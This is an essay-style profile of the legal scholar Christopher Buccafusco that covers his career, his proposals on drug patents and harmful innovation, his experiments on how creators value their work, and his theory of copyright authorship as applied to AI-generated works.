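# Christopher Buccafusco: career and work on creativity, copyright and generative AI

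## Education, academic posts and collaborators

Christopher Buccafusco is an American legal scholar who writes about creativity, innovation and intellectual property (IP), the law of rights in inventions, creative works and brands. Since 2022 he has been the Edward & Ellen Schwarzman Distinguished Professor at Duke University's law school. Much of IP law rests on guesses about creative people, such as what motivates them and how they use other people's work. Buccafusco tests some of those guesses with experimental methods from psychology and economics, and asks what should happen to the law where they are wrong. Since 2025 he has applied the same approach to generative AI, which is trained on large collections of existing works and produces new text, images or music on request.

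He began in the sciences at Georgia Tech, switched to an interdisciplinary humanities programme, and graduated with a degree in science, technology and culture. He then took a law degree at the University of Georgia, finishing in 2004. It went badly at first, and he told Duke Law, for *Buccafusco, wide-ranging scholar of innovation, creativity, and intellectual property law* (2022), that he had been "a really grumpy first-year student" until he started talking to faculty about research. While studying for a master's degree in the history of culture at the University of Chicago, he learned his method of bringing other disciplines to bear on legal questions and met two lasting co-authors, the legal scholars John Bronsteen and Jonathan Masur. His entry in Duke's faculty directory, Scholars@Duke's *Christopher J Buccafusco*, dates the master's to 2015, but the three men must have met well before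 then, because they were publishing together by 2008.

His first teaching post was a visiting assistant professorship at the University of Illinois in 2008–09. He moved to Chicago-Kent College of Law in 2009, gained tenure in 2013, and co-directed its Center for Empirical Studies of Intellectual Property. Students named him professor of the year in his first year there, and in 2013 he won a teaching award that the college's parent university gives to one faculty member. He visited Cardozo School of Law in New York in spring 2014 and joined it as a professor in 2015. He ran Cardozo's IP and information law programme from 2016 and was associate dean for faculty development from 2017, holding both jobs until he left for Duke in 2022. The Duke Bar Association gave him its Distinguished Teaching Award in 2024, according to his current Duke Law profile, *Christopher Buccafusco*.

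For more than a decade he has also helped run an annual workshop on empirical methods in IP with the US Patent and Trademark Office and Northwestern University's law school. Cardozo was the third sponsor while he taught there, and Duke is now. He regularly teaches torts and copyright, along with a summer course on international and comparative IP. In spring 2026 he added a course that Duke Law lists as *Innovation Policy, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law*.

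Most of his articles have co-authors, who tend to differ by subject. Christopher Sprigman is his main partner on the experiments about how creators value and make their work. Mark Lemley and Jeanne Fromer have written with him on design, and how to protect a product's appearance without giving anyone a monopoly on how it works. Rebecca Tushnet joined him on how courts infer copying in music cases. He writes about well-being with Bronsteen and Masur, and about harmful technologies with Samuel Weinstein and Joseph Blocher. Duke Law's *Bibliography* lists as forthcoming "Intellectual Property Sandboxes", with Masur and Arti Rai, and "Style Marks", with Sari Mazzurco. Like his own "Copyrighting Style" (2025), "Style Marks" is about who, if anyone, should own an artistic style.

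### Happiness and the price of drugs

Buccafusco's work with Bronsteen and Masur grew out of research on happiness, particularly the finding that people get used to new circumstances, including bad ones, more than they expect to. The three applied this finding to the settlement of lawsuits in 2008 and to criminal punishment in 2009. In "Welfare as Happiness" (2010), they defended the general claim behind this work, that a person's well-being consists in feeling good rather than in getting what one wants or living up to some ideal of human nature. In their book *Happiness and the Law* (2015), they argued that lawmakers should judge policies by their effect on well-being in this sense.

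Buccafusco and Masur's argument about patents in *Drugs, Patents, and Well-Being* (2021) illustrates what that would mean in practice. A new drug costs millions to develop but usually little to manufacture. Without patents, rivals could wait to see which drugs worked and then sell copies at prices that didn't have to cover research. Firms would foresee this and not do the research. A patent solves the problem by giving the inventor an exclusive right for twenty years from filing. Ten to fourteen of those years typically remain when the drug reaches the market after its trials, and during that time the firm can charge a monopoly price.

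A patent on something nobody buys is worth nothing, so the market determines how much a patent is worth. Buccafusco and Masur think the market for drugs does this badly. The doctor picks the drug, an insurer or the government pays for most of it, and the patient takes it. People who would gain enormously from better treatments for malaria or tuberculosis often cannot pay for them, while a firm can make a lot of money from a "me-too" drug, which treats a condition that already has good drugs. When US regulators approved pitavastatin in 2009, it was the eighth statin on the market, and the first had been available as a cheap generic for eight years.

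The figures they collect are fairly damning. Several use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies years of life by a health score from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), so four extra years at 0.65 count as 2.6 QALYs. In one study of 102 new drugs, 32% added no QALYs over the existing treatment or did worse, and nineteen were both less effective and more expensive. In another study, the median gain was 0.09 QALYs, about a month of good health. In a third, the French health authority found no added benefit in 169 of 352 drugs, and the low-scoring drugs were not significantly cheaper than the rest. The evidence is mixed on whether me-too drugs bring prices down through competition.

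So Buccafusco and Masur would tie the length of a patent to the good the drug does. In the sixteenth year the owner could apply to the Patent and Trademark Office for an extension, with the burden of proving the drug's total benefit:

*W* = *n* × *L* × (*H*₁ − *H*₀)

Here *n* is the number of people who benefited, *L* the years of life affected for each, and *H*₁ and *H*₀ their quality of life with the drug and without it. A drug that arrives second gets credit only for what it adds to the first. Below 100,000 QALYs there is no extension, at 600,000 the owner gets five more years, and in between the extension rises in proportion:

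extension in years = 5 × (*W* − 100,000) ÷ 500,000

A drug worth 350,000 QALYs would thus get two and a half years. Patents on drugs that add little or nothing would become easier to challenge. The article acknowledges that Neel Sukhatme and Gregg Bloche published a similar idea first, though they seem to have favoured counting benefit per patient.

Because the article counts total benefit, a drug that greatly helps a small number of people can miss the threshold for an extension. In one of the article's examples, a drug saves 3,000 people, each of whom lives another forty years at a quality of 0.7. The total is 84,000 QALYs, too few for any extension. Gleevec, a leukaemia drug that adds about four QALYs per patient, would probably also miss the threshold because so few people have the disease. Ezetimibe, a cholesterol drug, adds only 0.172 QALYs per patient, but some 67 million Americans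 have high cholesterol. If a tenth of them took it, the total would be 1.1 million QALYs and the drug would get the full five years. This result is consistent with the article's aim of maximising total welfare, but it is a little awkward because the article's stock example of a wasteful drug is another cholesterol pill.

The main objection to scoring welfare this way is that it favours the young. Saving a ten-year-old who will live another seventy years scores far higher than giving a seventy-year-old another ten, and many people think that all lives have equal value. Buccafusco and Masur accept this consequence. They argue that firms should put more effort into saving people with long lives ahead of them, and that if the old will pay more for medicine, it is mostly because they have had longer to build up wealth. This will satisfy readers who already think that total welfare is what counts,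 but I doubt it will persuade anyone else, and it isn't really meant to.

QALYs may also undervalue life with a disability. The health scores behind them come from medical professionals and the general public, and healthy people tend to overestimate how bad illness and disability feel because they forget that people adapt. Buccafusco and Masur would rather ask patients how they feel, by prompting them at random moments through their phones. They use QALYs only because happiness data are scarce. They add, correctly, that a wrong baseline doesn't matter when a drug improves someone's life, since only the improvement counts. But when a drug saves lives, the whole of *H*₁ counts, so scoring life with a disability too low undervalues the drug.

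A longer monopoly also keeps cheap generics from people who need them. Buccafusco and Masur concede that only evidence can settle whether better drugs would make up for this. They would forbid firms to raise prices during an extension, and they note that a drug most patients couldn't afford would not earn one. Other scholars would leave patent terms alone. Hemel and Ouellette (2023) want the federal government to reward social value through the prices it pays for medical innovations. Syed, in *Does Pharma Need Patents?*, goes further and denies that drugs make a special case for patents. He argues that the data about a drug most needs support, and that patents are a poor way to pay for it.

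### Inventions that do harm

In *Antisocial Innovation*, Buccafusco and Weinstein (2024) describe a legal system that spends billions of dollars a year to encourage innovation but seldom evaluates whether a given innovation is good. They focus on innovations that benefit their makers and customers but do greater harm to everyone else. Bump stocks, which let a semi-automatic rifle fire like a machine gun, are almost purely harmful, but most cases are mixed. When California banned menthol and other flavourings in cigarettes, some manufacturers switched to a synthetic chemical that cools the throat as menthol does but adds no unlawful flavour. Pricing algorithms help sellers but will probably cost shoppers money.

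In a 2023 draft, Buccafusco and Weinstein sort the harms into six groups. Five are harms to individuals, the environment, competition, labour and privacy, and the sixth covers damage to democracy, stability and the fair distribution of resources. They then borrow administrative law's precautionary principle, which favours regulating a new activity that poses a meaningful risk. They argue that patent and antitrust law follow an "Inverse Precautionary Principle", which presumes that new things are valuable. They would drop this presumption, adjust the incentives, and scrutinise some products more closely before they reach the market. The abstract of the published version describes artificial intelligence as "potentially catastrophic", a phrase absent from the draft's abstract.

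A catalogue like this shows how many kinds of harm there are, but the case for dropping a general presumption depends partly on how common they are, which the catalogue cannot show. *Patent Law's Externality Asymmetry* makes a more structural argument for the same worry, that patents let inventors capture some of the benefit they bring to others but do little to make them bear the harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes the opposite side, though not in answer to Buccafusco and Weinstein, and warns that lawmakers who hurry to respond to each new technology often do more damage than the technology would. With Blocher, a colleague at Duke, Buccafusco has since written about firearms in "Technologies of Violence" (2025), an article on law, markets and innovation for gun safety.

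### The law in outline

The US Constitution lets Congress grant authors and inventors exclusive rights for limited times to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts". Most American courts and scholars read this as a bargain over incentives. The public accepts higher prices and less freedom to copy in return for works and inventions that would otherwise not exist. Patents cover inventions that are new, useful and not obvious, and generally bind even a rival who arrived at the same invention independently. Copyright covers creative works such as books, songs, pictures, films and software, and usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. Trademarks serve a different purpose, protecting the names, logos and other signs that buyers use to tell one company's goods from another's, and can last as long as the company keeps using them.

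Copyright protects only original works. In a 1991 case about telephone directories, the Supreme Court held that a work is original if the author did not copy it from someone else and it shows at least a spark of creativity. An alphabetical list of names and numbers does not qualify. Even in an original work, copyright protects the way the author expressed an idea, not the idea itself, a rule lawyers call the idea/expression distinction. Anyone may write a comedy about a Jewish and an Irish family whose children marry, as a federal appeals court held in 1930, but may not copy the dialogue of an existing one. The judge in that case, Learned Hand, thought that nobody would ever be able to fix the boundary between idea and expression.

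To win an infringement case, the owner must prove that the defendant copied the work. Since few people admit to copying, courts usually infer it from the defendant's access to the earlier work and the similarity between the two. The owner must also prove substantial similarity, meaning that the defendant's work is too much like the protected parts of the original. Someone who created a work independently has not infringed, however similar the two works are.

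A defendant who copied may still plead fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Purpose can decide a case, but it is not always obvious what counts as a purpose. Disney and other studios sued Midjourney, whose system generates images and video, and Midjourney asked for documents about the studios' own use of generative AI. It argued that if the studios built such systems too, they were conceding that the technology makes something new. The court rejected that reasoning in June 2026, citing the Supreme Court's remark that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and not for another. Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, disagreed with the court because the purpose seemed the same to her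 and only the user had changed.

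## Experiments on how creators value and make their work

Copyright and patent law give rights first to creators, who often have to sell or license their work to someone who can exploit it, since novelists seldom own printing presses and engineers seldom own factories. The law mostly protects these rights with what lawyers call property rules, under which nobody may use a work without the owner's permission, so the two sides have to agree on a price. Under a liability rule, anyone may use the work but has to pay a price that a court, legislature or agency sets. American musicians can record cover versions of songs on those terms.

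The case for property rules is that buyers and sellers know better than officials what a work is worth. This argument depends on people valuing a thing about equally whether they are buying or selling it. If they do, and bargaining takes little time or money, rights should end up with whoever values them most, regardless of who had them first.

Economists and psychologists had reason to doubt this well before Buccafusco and Sprigman studied it. In one experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half the students in a classroom and let them trade. Since chance decided who got a mug, about half of the mugs should have changed hands. Only about a quarter did, because the median seller wanted more than twice what the median buyer would pay. This tendency to ask more for something you own than you would pay to get it is called the endowment effect. Buccafusco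 and Sprigman wanted to know whether it also applies to IP, where someone who sells a licence keeps the work. They also suspected that creators would ask for even more than people who merely own a work, and later named this extra amount the creativity effect.

### Poems and paintings

Buccafusco and Sprigman (2010), in *Valuing Intellectual Property*, set up a small market in haiku. They paid people around Charlottesville, Virginia, most of them undergraduates, $15 each to take part. Each author wrote a poem that competed with nine others for a $50 prize, which a poetry expert would award. The author then stated the lowest price she would accept for her chance of winning, though she would keep the poem itself. A bidder read the poem and stated the most he would pay for that chance. If his figure was at least as high as hers, he paid it and got the chance. They could not negotiate. A third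 group, the owners, set a selling price for the chance of winning with a poem someone else had written.

Ten poems competed for a $50 prize, so the average chance of winning was worth $5, even though better poems had better chances. Bidders offered $10.38 on average, while authors wanted $22.90 and owners $21.23. This showed a clear endowment effect but no creativity effect, since the difference between authors and owners was not statistically significant. Letting everyone read all ten poems first made little difference. The gap between offers and asking prices also persisted when a random draw, rather than an expert, chose the winner and the poems' quality no longer mattered.

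Optimism partly explains the authors' high asking prices. Authors in the contest put their chance of winning at 28% on average, while bidders put it at 16%. A 28% chance of winning $50 is worth $14, but authors across the two versions of the contest asked for about $21. Buccafusco and Sprigman attribute the other $7 to regret, saying authors wanted compensation for the risk that the poem they sold would win. They inferred this from the amount optimism didn't explain and did not measure regret directly.

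Participants in the earlier experiment wrote their haiku on request, and a haiku takes five or ten minutes. In *The Creativity Effect*, Buccafusco and Sprigman (2011) therefore studied people who had made something substantial for their own reasons. Students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago entered twenty paintings in two contests of ten, and a faculty member awarded a $100 prize in each. Forty law students were randomly assigned to be owners or buyers. Everyone saw the paintings before naming a price, which was again only for the chance of winning the prize.

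| Average price | Haiku, expert judge | Haiku, random draw | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an average chance | $5 | $5 | $10 |
| Creators would accept | $22.90 | $18.93 | $74.53 |
| Owners would accept | $21.23 | $15.98 | $40.67 |
| Buyers would pay | $10.38 | $5.60 | $17.88 |
| Owner's price ÷ buyer's | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Creator's price ÷ owner's | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Creator's price ÷ buyer's | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

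Owners of the paintings asked 2.3 times what buyers would pay, which is the endowment effect. Painters asked 1.8 times as much as owners, which is the creativity effect. Painters therefore asked more than four times what buyers would pay.

Painters gave themselves a 53% chance of winning on average, so ten of them would have needed more than five first prizes. Neither their emotional attachment to a painting nor the hours they had spent on it predicted their price. Buccafusco and Sprigman therefore attribute most of the effect to over-optimism. But over-optimism doesn't seem to explain the painters' whole price. A 53% chance of $100 is worth $53, and painters wanted about $75. Owners put their chances at 42% and wanted about $41, close to what that chance was worth. Painters did not expect to feel more regret than owners did, so regret doesn't easily account for the painters' extra $22. The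 cause matters for policy, because Buccafusco and Sprigman see good reason for the law to correct a creator's mistake and much less reason to override her feelings about her work.

A gap like this can stop a deal that would help both sides. Suppose a novelist would make $10,000 from the film rights to her book if she kept them, and a studio would make $20,000. Any price in between would leave both better off. But if she believes the rights are worth $30,000, they don't reach a deal and nobody makes the film. Her mistake would be much smaller than that of the painters, who asked for more than seven times what an average chance was worth.

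### How far the laboratory results reach

Paul Heald, a law professor who taught Buccafusco and later wrote with him, admired the care of the painting experiment but thought it too remote from any real market to support advice about the law. He pointed out in *Critiquing Buccafusco & Sprigman's The Creativity Effect (2011)* that only twenty painters took part and that nobody negotiated, whereas a painter who asks a gallery for $10,000 soon learns what the gallery thinks of that price. Heald would rather have watched artists deal with galleries or sell through Etsy, an online marketplace. A member of his audience replied that people who are bargaining have good reason to hide what they think a thing is worth. Sales records also leave out the deals that failed.

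The painters, unlike the owners and buyers, were art students, who may value art more. Buccafusco and Sprigman raise a related problem: people value a thing more the longer they have owned it, and the painters had owned their work far longer than the owners had. They reply that real creators usually keep their work for a while before selling it. That is a good answer if the aim is to predict what creators will charge, but it leaves open whether creating the work raises the price. A smaller flaw in the haiku study is that Buccafusco and Sprigman filled the three roles in the order in which people were scheduled, although they describe the groups as random in *Experiments in Intellectual Property* (2019).

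Klass and Zeiler (2013), in *Against Endowment Theory*, argue that mere ownership does not affect people's willingness to trade. The endowment effect disappears when experimenters change their procedures to rule out other explanations, and Klass and Zeiler want legal scholars to stop relying on it. Buccafusco and Sprigman had partly anticipated this criticism. Citing earlier work by Zeiler, they used "endowment effect" as a label for the gap in prices, not as an explanation of it, and they attributed the gap largely to optimism.

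This defends their interpretation better than their data. If flawed procedures can produce a gap between sellers and buyers, they may have produced some of this one. The creativity effect is less open to this objection, because painters and owners were both selling and had much the same instructions. Its weakness is the comparison between art students and law students.

Experience might also shrink the gap, as it has in some experiments with ordinary goods. Buccafusco and Sprigman answer that a poem has few close substitutes that would help its creator learn a market price, and that many creators never sell often enough to learn. They add that agents probably help. The owners in their experiment were meant to stand in for agents, but none had an agent's knowledge of the market.

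### Liability rules, registration and royalties

Buccafusco and Sprigman took the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices as a reason to reconsider property rules. Sellers who overvalue their work always err by asking too much, which makes deals more likely to fail. An official who sets prices will also make mistakes, but is as likely to set a price too low as too high, so a creator deciding whether to start a project can expect the errors to balance out. This assumes that the official's errors are unbiased, and an industry with good lobbyists could skew them.

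Buccafusco and Sprigman's most concrete proposal is to tie copyright remedies to registration. US copyright now arises automatically when someone writes a work down or records it, so it covers an enormous number of works with little commercial value. For these, closing a wide gap between the owner's price and the user's can easily cost more than the deal is worth. The Berne Convention, an international treaty, stops the United States from making copyright itself depend on registration, so they would change only the remedies. Only owners who had registered in time could get a court order to stop the use or claim the infringer's profits. Other owners could get compensation, which amounts to a liability rule. Buccafusco and Sprigman also suggest that courts lean towards fair use where inflated valuations would probably have prevented a licence.

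Some parties can solve the problem by contract. A publisher and an author who disagree about how well a book will do can still sign a deal that pays the author a share of sales. Buccafusco and Sprigman doubt that royalties would close a fourfold gap, because a painter who expects to win the whole prize is unlikely to accept a small share of it. Tracking sales also costs too much for small deals. They suggest letting employers and sponsors own more works from the start, since people who only owned a work asked for less than creators did.

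Making creators less optimistic could discourage them from creating, since few people with a realistic view of the odds would quit a steady job to write a novel. If the optimism starts before the work does, creators already expect more than they will get, and shorter or narrower rights might motivate them just as well. Optimism that starts only after the work is made would block deals without encouraging anyone to create. The painting experiment could not show when the optimism starts. The psychologist Piers Fleming, who commented on it alongside Heald, pointed to research on flat-pack furniture, in which people valued the furniture more only after they had successfully built it, and did not expect to. If the same is true of art, the optimism does little to encourage creative work.

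Critics at the time complained that scholars in this field moved too quickly from laboratory data to policy. In *Sprigman and Buccafusco on Behavioral Law and Economics and the Road from Lab to Law* (2010), Sprigman and Buccafusco agreed that their proposals needed more evidence, but replied that the usual preference for property rules had little evidence behind it either. Their reply is fair, although it is a better argument for doing more experiments than for changing the law.

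### The value of a credit

Many creators want credit for their work as well as money. A 2013 study by Sprigman, Buccafusco and Zachary Burns, described in Buccafusco and Sprigman's 2019 chapter, measured how much money creators would give up for credit. Two hundred people each entered a nature photograph in a contest with a $1,000 prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell their chance of winning. For one group, only money was at stake. The researchers told the other two groups that if they sold their chance and their photograph won, a major website would publish it, with the photographer's name for one group and without it for the other. People who could receive credit asked for significantly less than those in either of the other groups.

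The result was similar when the researchers repeated the test with 77 professional and advanced amateur photographers. This is Buccafusco and Sprigman's best reply to the objection that their participants are not real creators. But it doesn't confirm the creativity effect, because the study had no comparison group of owners who hadn't made the work.

American copyright law gives authors no general right to credit, so they have to bargain for it. In many other countries they start with the right, and a publisher has to bargain with them to give it up. A second experiment compared the two arrangements by asking photographers to license a picture to a graphic designer. Those who started with credit wanted $40.17 with their name on the design and $54.94 without it, a difference of $14.77. Those who started without credit wanted $42.36 without it and $38.75 with it, a difference of $3.61.

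A credit was thus worth four times as much to people who already had it. Sprigman, Buccafusco and Burns conclude that the law can make bargaining easier by giving such rights to whichever side is less attached to them, which would usually not be the creator. But easier bargaining is only one aim, and the two prices don't show whether $14.77 overstates the value of a credit or $3.61 understates it.

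### How much creativity to demand

In 2014 Buccafusco, Burns, Fromer and Sprigman tested whether people perform better under a high bar for creativity, like patent law's, than under a low one, like copyright's. About 800 people had 90 seconds to work on a mathematical puzzle based on the video game *The Oregon Trail*, with a chance of a bonus prize. In the control group, prizes were awarded at random. In the "copyright" group, everyone who finished entered the draw, and a better score improved their odds. In three "patent" groups, only the top 50%, 25% or 5% could win.

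The patent groups did modestly better than the control group, and the copyright group did no better. The pattern was broadly the same when about 800 other people had to think of unusual kinds of "key", where "monkey" counted as creative and "house key" did not. In a third test, people had to say what abstract drawings might show, and neither kind of incentive helped.

The researchers suggest that lawmakers consider raising the standard for copyright protection, but the evidence for this is thin. They found no benefit in the drawing task, which had more to do with the visual arts than the other two tasks did. A contest that lasts minutes is also weak evidence of whether someone will spend two years on a novel. Buccafusco and Sprigman concede that laboratory work in general has this limitation. They want researchers to study working creators and teams, and to run several versions of each test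 before drawing conclusions.

### Borrowing or working around

Most creators build on earlier work, which scholars call sequential innovation. A creator who wants to use work that someone else owns can pay for a licence or find a way around it. Bechtold, Buccafusco and Sprigman (2016) studied how people choose between these options. Each participant saw another player's solution to a game and could either borrow from it or earn a bonus by producing a sufficiently different one. The bonus stood in for the licence fee that a creator saves by working around a right. In one game, players loaded a wagon with the most valuable goods it could carry, and in the other they made six words from a set of Scrabble letters.

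A sensible player would borrow the other player's solution when the bonus was tiny and work around it when the bonus was large. About 70% worked around it whatever the bonus, so many lost money by working around when the bonus was small or borrowing when it was large. The researchers then kept the bonus fixed and varied the quality of the existing solution, from 60% to 80% to 100% of the best possible score. In the wagon game, the share who worked around it fell as it should, from 80.8% to 69.3% to 60.2%. In the Scrabble game, the share fell from 46.8% to 40.9%, then rose to 85.7% when the existing solution was already the best possible. That perfect list contained difficult words, so players could easily think of different ones, and they seem not to have considered whether those would score well. Bechtold, Buccafusco and Sprigman call such a shortcut an innovation heuristic.

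If creators behave like this outside the laboratory, making licences cheaper will encourage less borrowing than economists would expect. Julia Brueggemann and colleagues (2015) found a similar reluctance in another word game. When players could charge for their words, others made less valuable words of their own rather than pay. Bechtold, Buccafusco and Sprigman returned to the choice between borrowing from earlier work and working around it in "The Nature of Sequential Innovation" (2017).

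### Old works on the market

Buccafusco has also tested whether works suffer when their copyright expires and they enter the public domain, where anyone may use them. Supporters of longer copyright had warned Congress that such works would. Audiobooks of old novels, for example, would be worse with no owner to choose a good reader. For a study published in 2013, Buccafusco and Heald had listeners rate excerpts from real audiobooks. According to Heald, they posed as a company assessing readers and paid the listeners through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. The listeners rated recordings of public-domain books as highly as recordings of books still in copyright.

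This study is closer to real market conditions than the haiku contest, because professionals had made the copyrighted recordings for sale and the listeners had no stake in the answer. It covers only one of the harms that supporters of longer copyright terms predicted, and only one product. Buccafusco lists two Google grants for this line of research in 2011–12: $18,900 with Heald for work on the value of the public domain, and $69,000 with Sprigman for experiments on creativity and incentives. Google was then in a long dispute with authors over its scanning of books.

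"How Big Is Copyright's Second Bite?" (2026), by Buccafusco, Brent Lutes and Sean Tu, is an empirical study of another late stage, when US law lets many authors take back copyrights they signed away, usually after 35 years. The law is meant to help authors who sold their rights cheaply before anyone knew what their work was worth. But publishers can foresee losing the rights and may pay less for them at the start.

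Christoph Engel and Michael Kurschilgen (2011) found some evidence of this in an experiment on a German rule that gives authors a bonus when a work becomes a bestseller. The average price of a deal was 129 units of play money without such a rule, and 104 when an umpire could adjust the split afterwards. If publishers likewise pay less for copyrights that authors can reclaim, every author receives less upfront, including those whose books nobody wants 35 years later. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how many authors reclaim their rights and what those rights are worth by then.

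## What counts as authorship and as copying

It is harder to tell whether a garden, a list of part numbers or a machine-generated picture has an author than it is with the poems and paintings in Buccafusco's experiments. The Constitution allows copyrights only for the "Writings" of "Authors" and defines neither word. The Supreme Court requires a work to be original, slightly creative and fixed in a lasting form. A new brake pad for a car could meet all three requirements, but few people would call it a writing.

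### The intention to affect a mind

In *A Theory of Copyright Authorship*, Buccafusco (2016) adds a fourth requirement, that an author be a human being who intends to produce a mental effect in an audience, such as a thought, a feeling or a sensation. A writing is any medium that can produce such an effect. Nobody can own the effect itself, so everyone remains free to produce the same one, such as sadness. Copyright covers only how the author tried to produce it, such as a painter's choice of colours and shapes.

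His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Copyright exists to encourage creative work, and the public bears a cost for every right the law grants.
2. The promise of a copyright can encourage only people who, at the time, mean to make a work for an audience.
3. The law should therefore give no copyright to people who lack this intention.
4. Poets, composers and film-makers all try to affect minds, while inventors try to affect the rest of the world.
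5. So what makes someone an author is the intention to produce a mental effect.

Following the philosopher Jerrold Levinson, Buccafusco separates the kind of thing a person means to make from what she means it to convey. Only the first intention counts toward authorship. A sculptor who tries to make a lion is still an author if it looks like a house cat. Someone who makes a part to be hidden inside a house is not an author, even if the installer finds it beautiful and puts it on his kitchen table.

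The second step explains why accidents shouldn't earn rights. But Buccafusco also counts someone who writes a love poem to move a reader as an author, even though she probably gives no thought to copyright. The argument from incentives supports requiring an intention to move a reader, but it doesn't show that this intention is enough for authorship, as Buccafusco needs it to.

Courts have often considered whether a creator had other options. Under Buccafusco's definition, they would consider why she chose as she did. The telephone company in the 1991 directory case could have listed its customers in many ways but picked alphabetical order for convenience, so the order was not authorship. The plain instructions in a pasta recipe aren't authorship either, but Texan slang in a brisket recipe is. In the long software dispute between Oracle and Google, he would have sent the case back for evidence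 about why Oracle's programmers arranged their code as they did. His test would give programmers less protection, because most of them want their code to run well and don't much care whether it moves whoever reads it.

It would also cover much that courts have excluded. In 2011 a federal appeals court rejected a copyright claim over a flower garden in Chicago, reasoning that natural forces determined its form. Buccafusco finds this surprising, because someone who photographed the garden would count as an author, and the gardener had carefully selected and arranged the plants. Perfumes and restaurant dishes would qualify too. But he doesn't want Congress to protect everything that qualifies. Chefs create plenty without copyright, and the Constitution doesn't require Congress to protect everything it allows Congress to protect. If people could one day print a restaurant's dishes at home, Congress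 might reconsider.

Yoga is harder to classify. In 2015 another appeals court refused to protect Bikram Choudhury's sequence of poses, which it called beautiful but mainly functional. Under Buccafusco's definition, the sequence would be authorship if Choudhury chose the order to look graceful, but not if he chose it to stretch the spine. People also do yoga to calm their minds, though, and calm is a mental effect. Drugs raise the same problem. Buccafusco accepts in a footnote that a drug designed to produce particular mental effects may contain authorship, which is a large concession to make to keep a clear line between mental effects and all others.

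Some conceptual artists leave much of the result to chance or to other people. In a 2019 talk, *How Conceptual Art Challenges Copyright's Notions of Authorial Control and Creativity*, Buccafusco said that under copyright law, an artist with too little control over the result may not count as its author, while one whose result is too predictable may not count as creative.

Balganesh (2017) offers a rival account in *Causing Copyright*, arguing that courts have no workable way to examine whether someone actually caused a work to exist, although copyright law contains an unstated theory of causation. He wasn't replying to Buccafusco, but his argument suggests an objection. A patron who hires a painter may want the picture to move people just as much as the painter does. Buccafusco can answer that the painter chose the colours and shapes. That is surely right, but this answer depends on who did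 what, which cannot be settled by looking at intentions.

### Who owns what AI makes

American copyright law requires a human author. Balganesh's *Causing Copyright* describes how the Copyright Office declared that a photograph taken by a monkey lacked human authorship, and how a court dismissed a lawsuit on the monkey's behalf in 2016. Grimmelmann's *There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work* (2016) argues that copyright law does not recognise computer programs as authors and should not. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court denied copyright to a picture whose owner had named his AI system as its only author.

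More often, a person uses AI as a tool. The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that the user can own whatever she contributed herself, including her edits and her arrangement of the machine's material. The Office considers prompts alone insufficient because they give her too little control over what present systems produce.

Buccafusco presented his 2016 theory as a new approach to artificial intelligence, among other things. But in that article, none of his examples involves AI output, and he doesn't say when a user would own it. His definition settles only the simplest case, in which a picture has no author because no human meant to make it.

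Buccafusco's view of people who use AI systems can only be inferred. Someone who prompts a system for a melancholy seascape intends to affect viewers, but copyright covers only the manner of producing that effect, and the system determined most of the colours and shapes. She would therefore have little copyright protection, much as under the Copyright Office's rule.

Another passage in the article suggests the opposite, because Buccafusco lets creators adopt happy accidents. A designer who makes a bike rack to be useful and finds it is also beautiful may claim the beauty if he does so at the time, but not six months later when a friend points it out. A user who generates fifty seascapes and keeps the one that moves her has also adopted something. That probably isn't enough for authorship, because the designer built the rack himself and the user had AI make the seascape. If it is enough, users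 could qualify as authors far more easily under Buccafusco's theory than under the Copyright Office's approach.

### Keeping useful features out

Many objects mix authorship with invention. A motorcycle's petrol tank has to be hollow and shouldn't cause much drag, but its designer may also want it to look aggressive. Only the choices made to give it that look can be authorship.

In "Functionality Screens" (2017), Buccafusco and Lemley argue on economic grounds that only ordinary patents should protect function. Ordinary patents are much harder to get than copyright, which is automatic, or design patents, which protect a product's appearance. If these easier rights covered function, a company that had invented nothing could use them to keep rivals from making a product that works as well. In "Intelligent Design" (2018), they and Masur conclude that the existing rules for keeping function out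 of copyright and design patents are failing. They propose making design protection more expensive and stopping designers from holding several kinds of rights in the same design.

In "Fashion's Function in Intellectual Property Law" (2017), Buccafusco and Fromer argue that a feature of a garment is functional if it changes how people perceive the wearer's body. Stripes that make someone look taller are an example. The argument makes economic sense, because rivals need such stripes to make equally flattering clothes. But it fits badly with the 2016 theory, under which choosing the stripes is authorship because they work entirely in the minds of onlookers. Buccafusco can say that choosing a feature may be authorship even if the feature is too useful to protect, but then the mental-effects test isn't what separates copyright from patent.

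### What creators remember

Songwriters can copy a song only if they have heard it, but they may do so without knowing. In 1924 Judge Learned Hand believed a composer who swore that he had no memory of using the plaintiff's tune, but still ruled against him, reasoning that everything we hear "registers somewhere in our memories". George Harrison lost a case over "My Sweet Lord" in 1976 for the same reason.

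Buccafusco (2023), in *There's No Such Thing as Independent Creation*, traces this idea to Freud and Jung, who thought that the mind stores its impressions permanently. Psychologists have since found that people never store much of what they experience and forget much of the rest. People also misremember whether an idea was their own or someone else's. But they draw on memory whenever they create. Melissa Duff and colleagues found that patients with amnesia from brain damage did worse than other people on standard tests of creativity.

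Suppose a songwriter has heard three songs, with the features ABCDE, ABDFG and ACDEF, and then writes one with the features ABDEF. Her song shares four features with each of the earlier ones. To decide which one she copied, if any, a jury would have to know which songs she had stored in memory, how much of each remained there, and what came to mind as she wrote. Psychologists can't provide this information, and often the songwriter can't either.

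Tushnet (2022), in *Recommended reading*, called the article "tightly argued and persuasive". However, its title is stronger than its evidence, which shows that courts often cannot recognise independent creation, not that it never happens. Buccafusco says that he means independent creation as the law conceives of it, and he grants that Shakespeare did not copy Bob Dylan. He also admits that the research can be read both ways, since forgetting suggests that independent creation is more common than courts assume, while the role of memory suggests that it is rarer.

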